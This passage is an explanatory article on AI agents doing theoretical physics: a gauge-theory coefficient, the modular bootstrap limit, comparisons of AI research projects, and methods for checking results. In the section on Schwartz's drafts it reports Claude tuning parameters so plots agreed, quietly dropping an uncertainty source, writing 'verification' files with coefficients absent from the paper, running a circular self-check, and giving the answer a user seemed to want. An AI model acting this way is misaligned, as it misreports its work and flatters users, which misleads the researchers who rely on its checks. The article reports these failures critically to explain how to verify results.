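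The consequences for sphere packing come from this result, not Claude's, because the correspondence is exact only for U(1)^c. The previous best general upper limit on the density of a packing in d dimensions falls with d roughly as 2^(−0.5991d), a rate that had not been improved since 1978. The new limit falls as 2^(−0.6044d), which makes it lower by a factor of about 40 in 1,000 dimensions. The matching lower bound means that mathematicians will need a method other than that of Cohn and Elkies to improve the rate again.

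The U(1)^c problem gives some reason to trust c/9.08. *High-dimensional sphere packing and the modular bootstrap* computed the U(1)^c bounds numerically in 2020 and extrapolated them to infinite c. The extrapolation indicated that the method would improve the old packing limits exponentially, and the paper conjectured the rate that OpenAI's model later proved. Some of the same researchers had made the Virasoro extrapolation a year earlier. The success of extrapolation in the U(1)^c problem does not prove the Virasoro result right, but a true limit far from c/9.08 would be surprising.

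### The limit of the method and the largest gap

An exact limit of this type is a theorem about what the method can prove. The largest gap in any actual CFT may be lower, because the method uses only some of the requirements a CFT must meet.

At c = 1 one can see the difference in full. The CFTs with U(1) symmetry there describe a single field that takes its values on a circle of radius R. Each primary has two whole numbers, n for momentum around the circle and w for the number of times the field winds around it, and dimension

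Δ = n²/R² + w²R²/4.

The state with n = 1 and no winding has dimension 1/R², and the state with a single winding and no momentum has dimension R²/4. The product of these dimensions is always 1/4, so they cannot both exceed 1/2. The largest gap is therefore 1/2, at R = √2.

The spinless bootstrap cannot prove this. At c = 1 it corresponds to packing discs in the plane, and the distances in the honeycomb arrangement obey the swap. These distances give a list of energies with six states at 1/√3, or about 0.577, and only the vacuum below. No CFT in the family has these energies, but any spinless bound must allow them, so it is at least 15% too high. According to the 2020 study, the honeycomb value is conjectured to be the exact spinless limit at c = 1. Proving that conjecture would not change the largest real gap, which is 1/2.

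At large c the discrepancy may be wider. With U(1)^c symmetry, the exact limit of the method is now c/9.870. *The Spectral Edge at Large Central Charge and Black Hole Statistics* quotes a slightly higher value, c/9.797, which matches the packing rate of 1978. The largest gap in an actual theory lies between the exact limit and the typical gap of about c/17.1, but the exact solution of the bootstrap problem does not determine where.

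With Virasoro symmetry alone, there is similar evidence just above c = 1. *The Virasoro Bootstrap* (2026) describes a search for partition functions with a whole number of states at each energy. Near c = 1, the modular bound is c/6 + 1/3, or about 0.50. For c between 1 and 1.06, the search found no candidates with a gap between 0.3 and 0.5, though the bound allows them. The search used truncated partition functions, so it doesn't prove that the region is empty. The paper also uses crossing symmetry, the requirement that a correlation between four operators be the same whichever pair one combines first. This excludes a larger region near c = 1, but only for theories whose lightest operator has spin zero and does not appear in its product with itself.

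Pure gravity would have a gap of about c/12, and the spinless method cannot prove any large-c bound below that. The method therefore cannot exclude pure gravity, whatever the exact limit is. It also cannot show that pure gravity exists, because a theory can pass this kind of test and still be inconsistent.

The exact value determines which theories the method cannot exclude. Suppose the limit is 0.110c and someone proposes a theory with a gap of 0.10c. The lightest new object in this theory would be 20% heavier than the lightest black hole of ordinary three-dimensional gravity, and it would lack the black holes in between. Most physicists would doubt that such a theory exists. Yet the spinless method could not exclude it, even with more computer time and better functions. Before Claude's result, there was still a chance that these would help.

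Excluding it would require further conditions, most obviously that spin be a whole number. *The Spectral Edge at Large Central Charge and Black Hole Statistics* uses the complete modular symmetry to prove a slope of 1/12 for theories with irregular energy levels. Perlmutter takes two candidate partition functions with the same states up to (c − 1)/12 and subtracts one from the other, which cancels the vacuum and leaves only heavy states. From the spin-zero states that remain, he builds an L-function, a relative of the Riemann zeta function, which he can write either as a series over the energies or as a product over its zeros. Equating the two forms relates the lowest energy in the series to the statistics of the higher ones.

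The subtraction always compares two theories and limits only the smaller of their two gaps, so one exceptional gap can exceed the bound at each large c. If exceptions that grow in proportion to c occur, the argument gives a stricter bound for all the other theories at those values of c. Their gaps can then exceed (c − 1)/12 by at most an amount of order (log c)².

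## How the Claude agents worked, compared with earlier AI physics projects

Reed reports that for the gauge theory calculation, Claude ran a small research group of copies of itself and worked out almost every piece on its own. Each copy is an agent, an AI model that plans, runs code and continues a task over many steps. A subagent is an agent started by another agent. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a calculation with thousands of terms produces far more than that. A group of agents gets around this limit because each subagent needs only its own part of the problem and can return a result without all the working.

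The calculation of b can be divided easily among agents, because in principle they can evaluate different three-loop diagrams at the same time and add the results at the end, as long as they all cut off the infinite sums in the same way. The modular bootstrap problem requires two proofs, which are harder to separate because progress on one gives clues about the other.

People contributed before and after Claude's gauge theory calculation. Aharony and colleagues had set out the problem in 2003, and their 2005 calculation for pure Yang–Mills theory was a worked example. Afterwards, according to EconoTimes, a physicist checked several cases that were already known. Claude also did the second calculation, which used a different method.

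### Which Claude model did the work

The first preprint names only an internal Claude research model, while Anthropic's announcement of 9 November credits Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are one underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's full post of 17 November is headed "Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes", and the summary below the heading also credits "Claude", but the page's title and description for browsers and search engines name Fable 5.2.

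All of this is consistent if the internal model was an early version of Fable 5.2, because companies test models under internal names before release. But Anthropic also has research models it does not sell. One of them produced a result about the Riemann zeta function in August, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026). If such a model did some or all of the physics, the title without a version number is more accurate. The difference between the two titles is weak evidence at best, since Anthropic may just have wanted a shorter heading.

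Who can repeat the work depends on which model found b. Fable 5.2 is on sale at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. If it found b, any physicist with a research budget can set it the same problem several times and see how often it succeeds. Only Anthropic can run that test on an internal model.

### Four questions about autonomy

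News reports apply the word "autonomous" to many projects that divided the work between people and AI models in very different ways. It helps to compare who picked the problem, who picked the method, who corrected the errors, and who wrote the paper. The answers can vary independently. A physicist may choose a problem and leave everything else to the model, or may ask the model for problems and reject most of its suggestions.

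### Who picks the problem

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, chose a problem for Claude the way he chooses one for a graduate student. In an account that Anthropic published, he explains that students new to research get well-defined projects, often follow-ups to earlier studies, with established methods and a clear endpoint. These projects are almost certain to succeed, and the supervisor can quickly see where a student has gone wrong. More advanced students get open-ended problems. Schwartz gave Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, a problem suited to a second-year student.

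The problem concerned collisions between electrons and positrons, which produce sprays of other particles. Physicists describe the shape of the spray with a number called the C-parameter, which is 0 for two narrow jets flying apart and 1 for particles spread evenly in all directions. If a collision produces only three particles, they lie in a plane and C cannot exceed 3/4. The simplest prediction therefore stops abruptly at 3/4, although real collisions can produce more particles and reach higher values. Near 3/4, each further order of perturbation theory brings large corrections, so physicists have to add up the largest terms from all orders to get a reliable prediction. Schwartz had worked on the same effect in similar quantities, so he knew what a correct calculation should look like.

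Matt von Hippel wanted a calculation that physicists knew how to do in principle but that seemed out of reach in practice. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) explains that progress in mathematics, by contrast, comes from new ideas, and nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone has found it. He had tried a similar calculation himself when he was a theoretical physicist. *It Got to My Field* (4 gravitons, 2026) traces the challenge to a blog post half-jokingly titled "It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field". Claude met the challenge about a month later.

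The task was to compute a nine-loop amplitude in N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory, the theory in which Claude later calculated b. An amplitude is a quantity whose squared size gives the probability of a particular outcome when particles collide. Amplitudes get more complex quickly as the number of loops grows. In a closely related calculation, the answer has 636 terms at three loops and about 1.67 billion at eight.

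Von Hippel announced his challenge publicly before Claude solved it, which makes it better evidence in one respect than the other projects. When a company picks the problem, outsiders usually hear about it only if the model succeeds, so they cannot tell how many other problems it failed to solve.

People chose the problem that led to the zeta function result, but Claude ended up solving a different one. According to Scientific American, a team at Anthropic picked the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved and which most mathematicians would not attempt. The hypothesis is that all inputs at which the zeta function equals zero, apart from a known set of exceptions, have a real part of exactly 1/2. The team asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it, as quoted by Channel Insider. Claude failed, but went on to prove that a larger share of the zeros have this property than mathematicians had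 been able to prove before. Anthropic calls the result an unintended by-product of the request.

Schwartz later stopped pushing Claude towards his own problems and let it find ones that suited it, as he describes in *Claude-shaped science* (2026). This led him to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Similar calculations come up in very different sciences, and Claude found uses for the toolkit in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. Many of these connections were correct but interested no one in the field. Schwartz brought in experts, who steered the toolkit towards questions that mattered to them.

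Physicists had judged Claude's two problems interesting years earlier, so nobody had to do so in November. A published open problem comes with a statement of what would count as a solution, and there are already people who want it solved.

### Who picks the method

In February 2026, physicists and OpenAI's models took turns on a problem about gluons. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca, Skinner and colleagues (2026) studied collisions in which one gluon spins in the opposite sense to all the others. Textbooks give an amplitude of zero for these collisions at the lowest order, which has no loops. The physicists found that the usual argument fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way. They worked out the amplitude by hand for up to six gluons, but the formulas became very long. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and proposed a formula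 for any number of gluons. An internal version of GPT-5.2 then produced a proof in about 12 hours.

A prompt can also contain a large part of the method. Anthropic (2026) gives an example in a roundup from February. OpenAI had run an unreleased model on ten research-level mathematics problems and claimed correct answers to six of them. For a problem about networks, the prompt included an instruction to try "a BSS barrier type argument". This technique, named after Batson, Spielman and Srivastava, builds up a sum of matrices one term at a time while keeping its eigenvalues between two moving limits. The model still had to make the technique work, but it didn't have to find the technique itself.

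Human help can also be less direct. In 2025 GPT-5 rediscovered hidden symmetries of the equations around a black hole, which Alex Lupsasca, one of the physicists in the gluon project, had found earlier. It succeeded only after he had it solve an easier version in empty space. His choice of warm-up problem suggested a method, though he had not mentioned one.

Claude came up with the main idea in the jamming problem. Jamming happens when grains or other particles are packed so tightly that they suddenly become rigid, while their arrangement stays disordered. Near that point many quantities follow power laws, and a theory that Giorgio Parisi, Francesco Zamponi and three colleagues published in 2014 gave the exponents. Two of these, a and b (a different b from the one in the gauge theory), added up to 1 in every numerical calculation. Nobody could explain why, and Physics World's *AI model helps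 physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam* reports that Parisi and Zamponi couldn't answer the question for ten years.

Parisi first had Claude reproduce the numerical result from 2014 and then asked it to prove that a + b = 1. Live Science's *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI* quotes Zamponi, who quickly saw that the core idea of Claude's answer was correct. Lee (2026) adds in *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say* that the resolution was surprisingly simple. Two experts can miss a simple idea for ten years, and an AI model can keep trying simple ideas after many have failed.

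The zeta function work shows the same advantage on a larger scale. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's staff gave Claude no detailed mathematical guidance. Claude tried 650 ideas that failed, and used 60 instances of itself to examine different approaches and check the work. The human messages were mostly encouragement, such as telling Claude to believe in itself and keep going. This seems to have helped. Anthropic says Claude was sceptical of its finding at first and reached the final result only after some encouraging prompts. The company suggests that Claude had learned from its training data how hard open problems are and how limited AI models were. The person's job here was to keep the model from giving up, which takes very little mathematics but does require believing that the problem may be solvable.

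Claude's calculation of b was more like the nine-loop amplitude, since the literature already contained a method for each. Comparing the two by number of loops is misleading. Three loops on a hot sphere can be a serious obstacle, even though Claude had managed nine in empty space. At high loop order, physicists usually write an amplitude as a combination of known functions with unknown coefficients, then use symmetries and special cases to determine the coefficients, instead of adding up diagrams. Supersymmetry makes this possible by keeping the functions relatively simple. At a temperature above zero, however, supersymmetry no longer relates the contributions of fermions to those of the other particles, because the two behave differently around the circle of imaginary time. The sphere complicates the sums further.

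The modular bootstrap problem required more new ideas, because no published method gave the exact answer at large c. OpenAI's solution of the sphere packing version in August showed how such a proof could work, but did not apply directly to the Virasoro case.

### Who corrects the errors

Long calculations are difficult for AI models mainly because errors accumulate. If a model gets 99.9% of its steps right, it has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake and a less than 1% chance of completing 5,000. Finding such mistakes was the most laborious human task in Schwartz's project.

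By the third day of the project, according to Claw Times, Claude had finished 65 tasks, including a literature review, the first parts of the derivation and a 20-page draft. It had also got an old Fortran collision simulator running so that it could compare its formulas with simulated data. Because a single conversation would soon have become too long, Schwartz had Claude keep its notes in a tree of text files, with a summary for each stage and a detailed file for each task. Claude could then look up its earlier work.

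The draft looked professional, but Schwartz found serious errors when he read it closely. Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots agree instead of finding out why they disagreed. The central formula was also wrong, because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without making the necessary changes. Schwartz caught these errors because he was an expert on exactly this type of calculation, and a reader from a neighbouring field might have accepted the paper.

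The project took two weeks, 270 sessions with Claude and more than 110 drafts. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic Demonstrates AI’s Capacity for Frontier Theoretical Physics* describes the work as spread over seven stages. Schwartz edited none of the files himself, so he had to make every correction by instructing Claude.

Parisi and Zamponi needed fewer exchanges. According to Live Science, they went from the first request to a publishable solution in 40 prompts. Lee reports that the first proof contained many errors and that the two physicists then developed its approach themselves. Both had helped create the theory, so they were well placed to tell the proof's correct core from its faulty details and make use of it.

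Claude worked on the nine-loop amplitude for days from one prompt, at a cost of a few thousand dollars. It received no further prompts, so it had to catch its own mistakes. This was easier than it sounds because physicists usually know more conditions on an amplitude than they need to determine it, and a wrong answer will almost always violate one of the extra conditions. An agent can test these and start again if one fails.

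Mathematical proofs can be tested more strictly with Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. Eric Easley, an Anthropic staff member, worked with Claude on a Lean version of the zeta function result, which passed the standard validation tool. After that, people only need to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant to prove.

Claude's value for b has no such routine test, because it comes from long sums over diagrams that nobody has translated into Lean. The agents compared their results with known ones, and the second calculation gave an independent value. Physicists ordinarily do both. Unlike in Schwartz's project, Claude did most of this checking, while the physicist looked at selected cases.

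AI agents have also begun to look for errors in other people's work. Oppenheim used a group of Claude agents to examine the November 2026 paper on quantum gravity whose entropy derivation he criticised. The paper is by Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, an OpenAI physicist according to Antipov (2026), in *GPT-6 против Claude*. Oppenheim drew up a list of 21 known difficulties with the paper's approach. The agents judged that Chandrasekaran had solved one relatively small difficulty, worked around seven, tried to remove six through his starting assumptions and not addressed seven. Oppenheim accepts that the agents may have got some details wrong, but the main conclusion, that the paper doesn't justify its claims well enough, is his own.

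### Who writes the paper

Writing was among the first tasks that physicists handed over to AI. Claude wrote all the drafts in Schwartz's project, and the proof that Zamponi read on the plane was a finished document in LaTeX, the typesetting system that physicists use for papers. For the zeta function, Claude wrote the paper and a separate explanation of how it had arrived at the result. Anthropic also published an informal note with a more concise version of the proof.

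Parisi and Zamponi presented the jamming proof in their own paper. Because they had reworked the argument, they could explain each step without relying on Claude's text.

A paper's author list doesn't reliably show who did the work. Chandrasekaran's paper lists only him, but he developed a number of its proofs and calculations in constant dialogue with GPT-6 Astra, over several months and about 400 million tokens. Antipov notes that Chandrasekaran did not specify which tasks the model had solved or how independently it had worked. Readers would need that information to place the project on the scale.

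The projects compare as follows.

| Project | What people did | What the AI did | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-parameter, Claude Opus 4.5 | Chose the problem, supervised each stage, found the errors | Calculations, code and drafts | 270 sessions, over 110 drafts, two weeks |
| Gluon amplitudes, GPT-5.2 | Found the problem, solved it for up to six gluons | General formula and proof | About 12 hours for the proof |
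| Jamming, Claude | Chose the problem, repaired and developed the proof | Core idea and first proof | 40 prompts |
| Zeta function, internal Claude model | Asked for a larger result, encouraged Claude | Choice of a reachable problem, proof and paper | 60 instances, 650 failed ideas |
| Nine-loop amplitude, Claude | Set the challenge | The calculation | One prompt, days of running, a few thousand dollars |
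| Quartic coefficient b, Claude | Defined b in 2003, checked known cases | Almost every piece of the calculation, and a second calculation | A small group of agents |
| Quantum gravity, GPT-6 Astra | Chose the approach, signed the paper | Help with proofs and calculations | Several months, about 400 million tokens |

### Which human tasks have shrunk

Step-by-step supervision has decreased the most. Schwartz needed 270 sessions with a model from late 2025, while a single prompt was enough for the nine-loop amplitude by September 2026. Part of the difference comes from the tasks, since an amplitude has many built-in tests and Schwartz's calculation needed judgement about which approximations were valid. But the kind of help Claude needed also changed, from Schwartz telling it which part of the physics was wrong to Anthropic's staff mostly telling it to continue.

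None of these projects, even the earliest, needed much human work on algebra, programming or first drafts. AI now also does part of the search for a method. Claude had the core idea for the jamming proof, and in the zeta function work it tried and discarded hundreds of approaches without mathematical advice.

Chandrasekaran's project is a counterexample, because it dates from the same month as Claude's results and used one of the strongest models available, yet still took months of dialogue. This is probably because his problem had no agreed endpoint. Claude's agents could tell when they had a value for b, but no calculation can show that a proposed theory of quantum gravity is the right one. Cost does not explain the difference. At Fable 5.2's prices, 400 million tokens would cost between $3,200 and $16,000, depending on the split between input and output, which is not far from the bill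 for the nine-loop amplitude.

People therefore still do most of the work of turning a broad question into one with a recognisable answer. For b, they did this in 2003. Schwartz's experience with BootLoops suggests that AI models are weaker at deciding which answers are worth having, which he calls "taste". Somebody also has to know the subject well enough to notice when a finished-looking paper is wrong. Schwartz, Parisi and Zamponi learned to do that by carrying out the kind of calculations that AI models are now taking over.

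## How the two results were checked

No experiment can test either of Claude's results. The particles of N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory don't exist in nature, nobody can build a gauge theory on a small three-dimensional sphere, and the limit of the modular bootstrap is a statement about mathematics. Physicists therefore can't find a sign error in b by comparing it with measurements, as they eventually would for a sign error in a particle collider prediction.

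Publication also tested the results little. Hexagon screens each deposit automatically and a human moderator looks at it, but acceptance is "not a judgment of correctness, quality, or novelty". Hexagon also has no subject category for high-energy theory, the field of both results, so specialists may be slower to find the preprints.

Theorists therefore have to gain confidence in a result by reaching the same answer, or part of it, by more than one method. They have four main ways to do this.

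| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known special case | Wrong factors, missing terms and bad cutoffs in the parts that the special case uses | Anything in the parts that the special case switches off |
| Repeating the calculation by another method | Slips that belong to one derivation | A wrong assumption or formula that both derivations start from |
| Comparing with numerical results | A wrong constant or a wrong rate of growth | Gaps in the logic, and effects outside the range of the numerics |
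| Formal proof in a language such as Lean | Any invalid step | A correct proof of the wrong statement |

### Known cases for b

According to EconoTimes, a physicist checked several known cases of the calculation of b, but the article does not name the cases. Some candidates are obvious from the theory, and they differ a good deal in which errors checking them can reveal.

One check uses pure Yang–Mills theory. If the scalars and fermions are deleted from the calculation, it should return the 2005 result for gluons alone. The free theory shows roughly how sensitive such a test can be. Gluons contribute 6x² − 2x³ to the numerator of z(x). If a program left out the term −2x³, the Hagedorn temperature in the N=4 theory would fall from 0.37966/R to 0.37957/R, and a comparison to three digits would miss the error. In pure Yang–Mills theory the same error would lower the temperature from 0.759/R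 to 0.742/R, which is hard to overlook. But a program with five scalars instead of six would still pass, because the test removes all the scalars.

The Hagedorn temperature of the full theory is a more demanding case. A three-loop diagram contributes to b when all four of its faces wind around the time circle. When only two of them wind, the same diagram contributes to the u² term and hence to T_H. Harmark and Wilhelm had already found the corrections to T_H from integrability, without any of these diagrams. Written in terms of λ, their series begins

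T_H R = 0.3797 + 0.00481λ − 0.000175λ² + …

The two-loop diagrams have to reproduce the term in λ, and the two- and three-loop diagrams together have to reproduce the term in λ². A missing diagram or a careless cutoff would almost certainly make the last number wrong. The test is still incomplete, because it doesn't involve I, the coupling between the two-crest wave and the Polyakov loop, and doesn't check whether the four windings have been combined correctly.

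Physicists have used this kind of test before. In 2006, a year after the three-loop result for pure Yang–Mills theory, members of the same group used their method to calculate how the interaction shifts that theory's Hagedorn temperature, and they got the same value as independent work. The agreement is strong evidence for the method because the shift is a small finite number that remains after much larger contributions cancel, so an error in their treatment of the infinite sums would have shown up in it.

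The calculation can also be tested at zero temperature. The vacuum energy of the N=4 theory on the sphere doesn't depend on λ, because the contributions of fermions and of the other particles cancel at each order. A three-loop calculation with a cutoff that respects supersymmetry must therefore give exactly zero. This test involves all the particles and nearly all their interactions, so the program with five scalars would fail it.

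The transition that Hawking and Page found in 1983 is not a known case in this sense, although Reed mentions the match with it in the same sentence as Claude's comparison with known results. Hawking and Page's calculation holds at large λ, and b could have been positive without contradicting it. If anything, the match is a reason for a little extra care. Gravity and pure Yang–Mills theory both have first-order transitions, so most physicists would have guessed that b is negative, and a calculation biased towards the expected answer would have given the same sign.

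### What went wrong in Schwartz's drafts

Claude has drifted in this way before. In Anthropic's published account of the C-parameter project, Schwartz describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 for a plot with an uncertainty band that combined three sources. Claude decided that one of the three was too large and dropped it, then adjusted the curve because the curve wasn't smooth enough. The plot looked excellent, and comparing it with a known case would not have exposed the changes, because nobody knew beforehand how wide the band should be.

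The checks were also unreliable. When asked to confirm that its formulas agreed with simpler known ones, Claude repeatedly wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that were nowhere in the paper. In its code, it had multiplied a known expression by a correction factor and then observed that the known expression came back when the factor was 1, which is true of any correction factor, right or wrong. According to the draft, soft radiation, the emission of particles with very little energy, changes the C-parameter in proportion to that energy. But when Schwartz made Claude derive the effect from the beginning, it turned out to depend on the square of the particle's momentum out of the plane.

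Schwartz at first missed even the most serious error, the copied central formula, because it looked natural. He needed hours to be sure that the formula was the problem, but Claude corrected it after a single instruction. Claude also didn't know which of the field's standard cross-checks to use. Once Schwartz named a check, Claude carried it out in about five minutes, and each check revealed mistakes in the equations or the code.

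The model that calculated b is far more capable than Opus 4.5, so the rate of such errors is surely lower now, but they still affect how much a reported check can be trusted. In Schwartz's project, Claude's statement that it had verified a result was weak evidence, while a specific test with a specific expected number was strong evidence. It therefore helps that a physicist looked at the known cases. Naming them also matters, because a list would let a specialist see which parts of the calculation of b the tests covered.

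### Whether two calculations by Claude are independent

The preprint's other check on b is a second calculation by Claude, which used a different method and gave the same result. How much this adds to confidence in the result depends on how the two calculations could have gone wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that each calculation has a 20% chance of containing an independent slip, and that there is a 2% chance of a misconception that affects both in the same way. Before the second calculation, the first has about a 22% chance of being wrong. Two unrelated slips will hardly ever produce the same sign and the same three digits, so agreement between the results practically rules out slips. The chance of an error falls to 2%, all of it from the shared misconception, which the agreement does not make less likely.

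So the argument is about the size of that 2%. Schwartz has some evidence that it isn't negligible even between models from different companies. He had OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini check Claude's calculations. The models caught one another's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral after Claude had failed. But in a few places all three missed the same terms, and none of them could correctly apply a standard convention for removing infinities, which left a stray log(4π) in the result. All three presumably learned the subject from much the same textbooks and papers, and two copies of Claude have even more in common.

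They may also share a faulty source, such as the 2003 paper, which misprints the formula for the transition temperature. Two agents that copied the formula would agree, but both would put the transition twice as far below T_H as it should be. This misprint doesn't affect b, but one in an interaction term could.

The agreement on b is probably stronger evidence than agreement between two repetitions of the same work would be. A misconception usually affects a particular step, such as how to cut off a sum, and a different method may not include that step. If it does, the mistake will probably take another form. For example, two different cutoffs applied carelessly leave different remainders, so the resulting values of b would disagree. The agreed value was −1.48 × 10⁻³ λ², and a shared expectation that b is negative could explain agreement on the sign but not on the three digits.

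That last point holds only if the agents doing the second calculation had not seen the first result. Schwartz noticed that when he pressed Claude long enough, it would give the answer he seemed to want, whether or not it was justified. An agent with −1.48 in its notes can keep looking for errors until it gets that value, then stop. Human physicists do this too, which is why experimental groups often hide the final number from themselves until they have settled the analysis. Keeping the first value from the second group of agents would be easy, much easier than keeping it from a colleague in the same office.

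The precision needed to establish the sign of the coefficient b depends on how closely two terms cancel, because b is the difference between the three-loop part A and 2.05 I². If both terms are about as large as b, only a gross error could reverse the sign. If each were ten times as large as b, a 10% error in one of them would be enough. An outside calculation could settle the matter by giving separate values for A and I, which would let a specialist see which part disagrees. A group that used another company's model or its own computer algebra would also avoid at least some of Claude's habits.

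### Testing the bootstrap limit

EconoTimes and Reed describe checks only for b. The exact limit of the spinless bootstrap is in one respect easier to check than sums over thousands of diagrams, because a mathematician can read the proof line by line and find a flaw without repeating the search that led to it.

The limit can also be checked against earlier results. If Claude's result includes a formula for every c, the formula must give a gap of 1 at c = 4 and 2 at c = 12, where the E₈ and Leech lattices fix the answer. At large c, proven results require the slope to lie between 0.083 and 0.118. The 2019 extrapolation suggests 0.110.

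The numerical bounds are a better test for a formula that gives too high a bound than for one that gives too low a bound. The functional found by a computer search proves an upper bound, whether or not a better one exists. If a search has proved that the gap is at most 220 at some value of c, a formula that gives 240 as the best provable bound there must be wrong, but one that gives 210 might be right if the search had not yet converged. At moderate c this hardly matters, because the searches converge so well that a wrong formula would fail the comparison almost immediately.

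Numerical checks require more caution at large c. Friedan and Keller's numerics seemed to confirm Hellerman's slope of 1/6, but only because they kept the number of derivatives fixed while c grew. An analytic proof that exchanged two limits without justification could make the same mistake, and numerics that took the limits in the same order would seem to support the result.

An exact limit needs two proofs, which also check each other. If an algebra mistake changed the value from one proof, the two values would no longer match, and a change in one direction would make the proofs contradict each other. This helps catch errors in the constant, much as a second method does for b. It does not check the reasoning, because a proof can skip a necessary step and still give the right number.

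### What Lean would add

Lean would catch a skipped step. The bootstrap limit is a natural candidate for formalization in Lean because it is a theorem about functions with definite conditions. OpenAI distinguishes results that have a Lean version from those that don't. *Ten Advances* was followed by a much larger set of papers by an internal model. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which catalogues part of that set, marks which results have been formalized and repeats OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

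A Lean version of b would be far more work. Someone would have to define the gauge theory on the sphere, its perturbation series and the cutoff precisely enough for a computer before Lean could check the sums. A more modest version would take the list of diagrams as given and verify only the arithmetic. This would catch mistakes in the long sums, but not a diagram missing from the list.

Even when a formal proof is complete, people still need to check its definitions. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, describes a project close to the mathematics of the bootstrap. The Moonshine Conjecture, which mathematicians proved in 1992, links the largest of the exceptional finite symmetry groups to a function from number theory. Its formal version uses a library on vertex operator algebras, the mathematical counterpart of part of a two-dimensional CFT. Guu found that successful checks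 by Lean did not settle whether the definitions expressed the intended mathematics, or would still do so as the libraries changed. Reading the definitions takes expert time, so people may be tempted to skip it and build further results on unchecked definitions. Guu calls the accumulated risk "semantic debt".

In the bootstrap, for example, someone defining the spectral gap in Lean might write "state" instead of "primary". The vacuum has a descendant at dimension 2, so the "gap" would then never exceed 2, however large c is. Lean would accept a proof of that bound, and the bound would be true, but it wouldn't limit the mass of the lightest new object in a theory of gravity.

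## What the results say about quantum gravity

If Claude's value for b is right, the weakly coupled N=4 theory on a sphere deconfines in one jump. Turning that into a statement about black holes takes four premises:

1. Holographic duality holds at every value of the 't Hooft coupling λ, so the N=4 theory always describes some form of string theory in AdS.
2. At large λ, where AdS is smooth, black holes form in a first-order transition.
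3. At small λ, the gauge theory also has a first-order transition.
4. Deconfinement at small λ is the formation of a black hole, in some sense that survives when distances lose their meaning.

It follows that black holes form suddenly even where spacetime has no definite shape. Reed describes this as the same sudden switch at both extremes. Some of the premises behind this conclusion are more secure than others.

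### Duality at small λ

At large λ, physicists can test the unproved duality by comparing a calculation in the gauge theory with one in string theory. At small λ, no agreed description of the strings is precise enough to predict the order of the transition. In practice, physicists then treat the duality as a definition and take the gauge theory's behavior to be the behavior of strings in a space that small.

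This makes the premise fairly safe, but it also means that a negative b does not confirm the duality, since a positive b would not have refuted it.

### How alike the two transitions are

The premise about large λ is the most secure of the four, because Hawking and Page needed little more than general relativity. String theory complicates this by adding the five-sphere. In *The phase diagram of the D1-D5 CFT and localized black holes*, Aharony, Frumkin and Mehl (2026) review what happens as the energy in the box rises. At first, a small black hole sits at one point of the five-sphere. When it grows to about the radius of curvature, it abruptly gives way to a black hole that covers the five-sphere evenly. At a fixed temperature, the localized black holes never dominate.

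Aharony, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, and two colleagues describe the phase diagram at weak coupling as similar to the one at strong coupling, except that it has no localized black holes. The long strings turn directly into the evenly spread phase. Weak and strong coupling therefore look alike when the system is in contact with a heat bath, but less so when its energy is fixed.

The two transitions also have barriers of very different heights. At the transition temperature for large λ, the small black hole at the top of the barrier has a free energy of 0.098N² in units of the temperature. The barrier at λ = 1 is 0.000023N², about 4,000 times lower, and at λ = 0.1 it is lower by another factor of 100. With 1,000 colours, the barrier at large λ is about 98,000 times the temperature, and a gas could stay overheated practically forever. At λ = 0.1, the same number of colours gives a barrier of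 0.23 times the temperature, which ordinary fluctuations cross all the time. Both transitions are first-order when N is infinite, but at small λ this is noticeable only when N is very large.

### Whether the hot phase is a black hole

The fourth premise has the least support because it rests on a convention, proposed in 2003 and reasonable, of calling a phase a black hole if the Polyakov loop is nonzero.

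Two physical reasons support the comparison with black holes. The hot phase has an entropy of order N², as a large black hole does. Also, because b is negative, the gauge theory has unstable states that cool as they gain energy, like the small black hole in AdS. With a positive b, these states would not exist near the transition. So Claude's result makes the comparison more convincing, apart from the question of suddenness.

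The main reason for doubt is that a weakly coupled plasma settles down much more slowly than a black hole. A large black hole in AdS absorbs a disturbance and settles down in a time of about 1/T. The plasma takes longer by a factor of very roughly 1/λ² because its particles rarely collide, and at λ = 0 they never do. A phase that has the entropy of a black hole but can't absorb disturbances quickly is a black hole only in a thermodynamic sense.

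### Couplings in between

The negative sign of b matters mainly because it allows an unbroken line of first-order transitions from small to large λ. With b negative, the transition is first-order at both ends, so an unbroken line is the simplest possibility, though the order could still change along the way and then change back. Had b been positive, the pattern of transitions would have had to change at least once.

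Three-dimensional gravity gives some support to the simple picture. Kraus, Sivaramakrishnan and Snively (2017) recall in *Black holes from CFT* that two-dimensional CFTs with a large central charge and few enough light states all have the same thermodynamics as gravity in AdS, including the Hawking–Page transition. These conditions do not involve the coupling, and a theory can meet them whether or not its dual spacetime is smooth.

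The CFT that Aharony, Frumkin and Mehl study is dual to string theory on three-dimensional AdS, with a three-sphere and a four-dimensional torus as the extra dimensions. Like the N=4 theory, it has a limit in which it is free and another in which general relativity applies. In the free limit, a phase of long strings at the temperature 1/(2πL) leads directly to a phase that obeys Cardy's formula. In the other limit, the Hawking–Page transition to a BTZ black hole happens at exactly the same temperature, because the swap of the two circles fixes it. In the N=4 theory, the transition temperature differs by about a quarter between the two limits.

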